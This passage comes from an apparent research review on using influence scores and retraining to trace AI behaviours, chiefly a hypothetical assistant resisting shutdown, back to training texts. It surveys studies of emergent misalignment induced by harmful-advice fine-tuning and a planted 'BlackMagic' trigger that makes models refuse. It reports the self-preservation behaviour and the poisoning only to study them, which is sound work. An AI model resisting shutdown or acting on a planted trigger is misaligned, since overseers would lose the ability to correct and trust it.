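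Experiments on shared data also show agreement beyond chance. Luo and colleagues' top lists overlapped far more than random lists would. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, because they tested scores by deleting examples and retraining. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on about 5,900 examples of harmful advice, which caused emergent misalignment. They trained 12 models for each deletion, using four initialisations and three data orders, to average out noise.

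After training on harmful career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to about 45% of test questions. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Deleting the fifth with the highest scores lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Scores from one model family were also useful for filtering another family's data. These results are more encouraging than those of Luo and colleagues, whose deletions had no reliable effect. The difference may be because every example here was harmful and the whole dataset pushed the model in one direction.

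The patterns that Nishida and colleagues found across seeds suggest that claims about broad kinds of text are safer still. For example, the claim that fiction about rebellious machines may have played a part does not require two models to rank individual stories in the same order.

### The case against

Paulo and colleagues also found that scores from another model never worked as well as the model's own. The models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful but differed on which were the most influential. Some of the transfer may therefore reflect how harmful the advice is, which a reader could judge without attribution. Luo and colleagues found examples whose influence scores had opposite signs in different model families. A proxy with the wrong architecture can lose most of its predictive power, even after it is trained to copy the target's outputs.

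All these results come from favourable conditions. The proxy and the target shared their training data, so the first two premises held automatically. A company may also train on licensed books, private conversations or text written by its own models. If the real cause is in that data, searching a public collection can find only the nearest substitute, which may look convincing.

Using more proxies does not remove errors they share. Ten open models might all rank the shutdown story first because it repeats words from the query. They might also all lack the post-training data that taught the closed assistant to protect itself. In either case, their agreement would be misleading.

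### One claim at three strengths

The investigator could state the finding about the shutdown story in three ways.

The claim *this story caused the answer* means that the assistant would have behaved differently if the company had trained it without the story. Supporting that claim with influence scores requires all five premises to hold for a single document. It also requires the score to predict the result of retraining, which influence scores often fail to do. The effect of one story is also likely to be tiny. Tice and colleagues removed all the text about AI that their filter caught, 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the model still made misaligned choices 31% of the time. Proxy scores cannot support a claim this strong. It would be better evidence if the assistant reproduced a long, distinctive passage from the story word for word. That would suggest that it trained on the story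 or a copy, but not that the story made it resist shutdown.

*Stories and articles about AIs that resist control contributed to the answer.* This claim requires only that the closed model trained on many such texts and that their combined effect survived post-training. The filtering experiment supports it. Removing the text lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stories about rebellion. The error bars cover eight prompt wordings, not repeated training runs. For a closed assistant with different data and post-training, this evidence supports saying only that such texts "may have contributed" to the answer.

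*Text of this kind is a candidate worth testing.* The investigator now claims only that proxies point to such text more than a suitable baseline does, such as a keyword search or a set of random documents. Unstable scores are less of a problem because a wrong candidate leads only to one unnecessary test. The claim is useful only if the investigator names a test that could rule the candidate out, such as training an open model without the text and checking whether it resists shutdown as often as before.

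### What an outsider can check

The easiest check is to repeat the scoring on several seeds and model families, with the same texts and method. Public models with several seeds are mostly small. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses between six and ten Pythia runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, but only two at 6.9 billion. The investigator should report the spread of ranks and signs, including the runs that disagree. If a text ranks third with one seed and 40,000th with another, an average rank would hide how much the result depends on the seed. Agreement between families is better evidence than agreement between seeds, because runs that differ only in seed share a design and a corpus.

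A second check is to try the method on a case with a known answer. *DataDignity* (2026) continued training open models on invented encyclopedia articles, then asked questions whose answers came from those articles. The collection also included rewritten versions, which count as correct sources, and decoys, which don't. An investigator could train two open models on such a collection, use one as a proxy for the other, and count how often the method finds the right article. Success would be weaker evidence that the method can trace a habit such as resisting shutdown, which probably comes from many texts.

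Retraining an open model without the suspected text tests the cause directly, but only for that model. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs used about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common AI chip. The comparison also needs a control run that includes the text and uses the same hardware and software. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the published settings, but on eight chips instead of the original 32, and the new models differed more than the researchers expected. One, trained with a newer version of the software, was much less prone to subliminal learning than the trend among the other models suggested. A researcher who compared a filtered run with a released model could mistake such a difference for the effect of removing the text. A second control, with the same amount of random text removed, would separate the effect of removing that subject from the effect of having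 less data.

### Attribution through a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models without seeing the weights. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) used such a service in *Daunce* to perform what they describe as the first data attribution on proprietary language models.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 exam questions. In 500 of these, they had inserted the word "BlackMagic" and replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. They then made 50 variants of each model, fine-tuning each variant further on 512 randomly chosen examples. For every variant *k*, they obtained the loss *L*ᵢ on each training example *i* and the loss *L*_q on a query *q*. The basic score is the covariance of the two losses across the *K* variants:

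score(*i*, *q*) = 1/(*K* − 1) Σₖ (*L*ᵢ(*k*) − mean of *L*ᵢ)(*L*_q(*k*) − mean of *L*_q)

In practice, Pan and colleagues used the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Suppose the query's loss is 1, 2 and 3 on three variants. An example with losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on those variants gets a score of 1, while one with losses of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 gets −0.5. They show that, under several approximations, the expected covariance is proportional to an influence function, so the method needs no gradients from the closed model.

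When a query contained the trigger word and the model refused, the top-ranked examples consistently included planted ones. The evidence is a few randomly chosen queries, with no success rate. The planted examples also shared a rare word and an identical answer, so a keyword search would probably have found them too. Most importantly, the method traced the refusals to data the researchers had supplied and attributed nothing to OpenAI's pretraining data.

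An outsider could fine-tune a closed model on stories about rebellious machines and see whether it resists shutdown more often. This would measure how the finished model responds to such stories, but it wouldn't show whether they were in the original training data. A more promising use of fine-tuning is to test an open model as a proxy. The investigator could fine-tune both models on the same examples, score those examples on each, and compare the two lists of scores. This would test the fourth premise on the closed model itself, at least for fine-tuning. The test requires a service that offers both fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models return no log-probabilities.

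### What only the developer can check

A developer can search its training data for the shutdown story and its near-copies, count them, and check whether a filter removed them. This settles the second premise without influence scores. An outsider can only guess, using membership inference or looking for memorised passages.

The developer can also test saved checkpoints to find when the behaviour first appeared. If the model resisted shutdown before post-training, pretraining text becomes a more likely source. If the behaviour appeared only afterwards, the investigator should look first at the post-training data, which a public web collection probably doesn't contain. Even if the behaviour was present throughout, its cause may have changed, so the developer would need to repeat the post-training on a model pretrained without the suspected text.

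Computing scores on the target's weights removes the differences between proxy and target, but not the errors of the attribution method. Even this may take too much compute, as it did for Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic. Retraining the largest models without a suspected group of documents would take far more. A developer can instead retrain a smaller model with the real data mixture and post-training, leaving out those documents. The result would still have to hold for the larger model, but the developer would not have to guess what the closed model was trained on.
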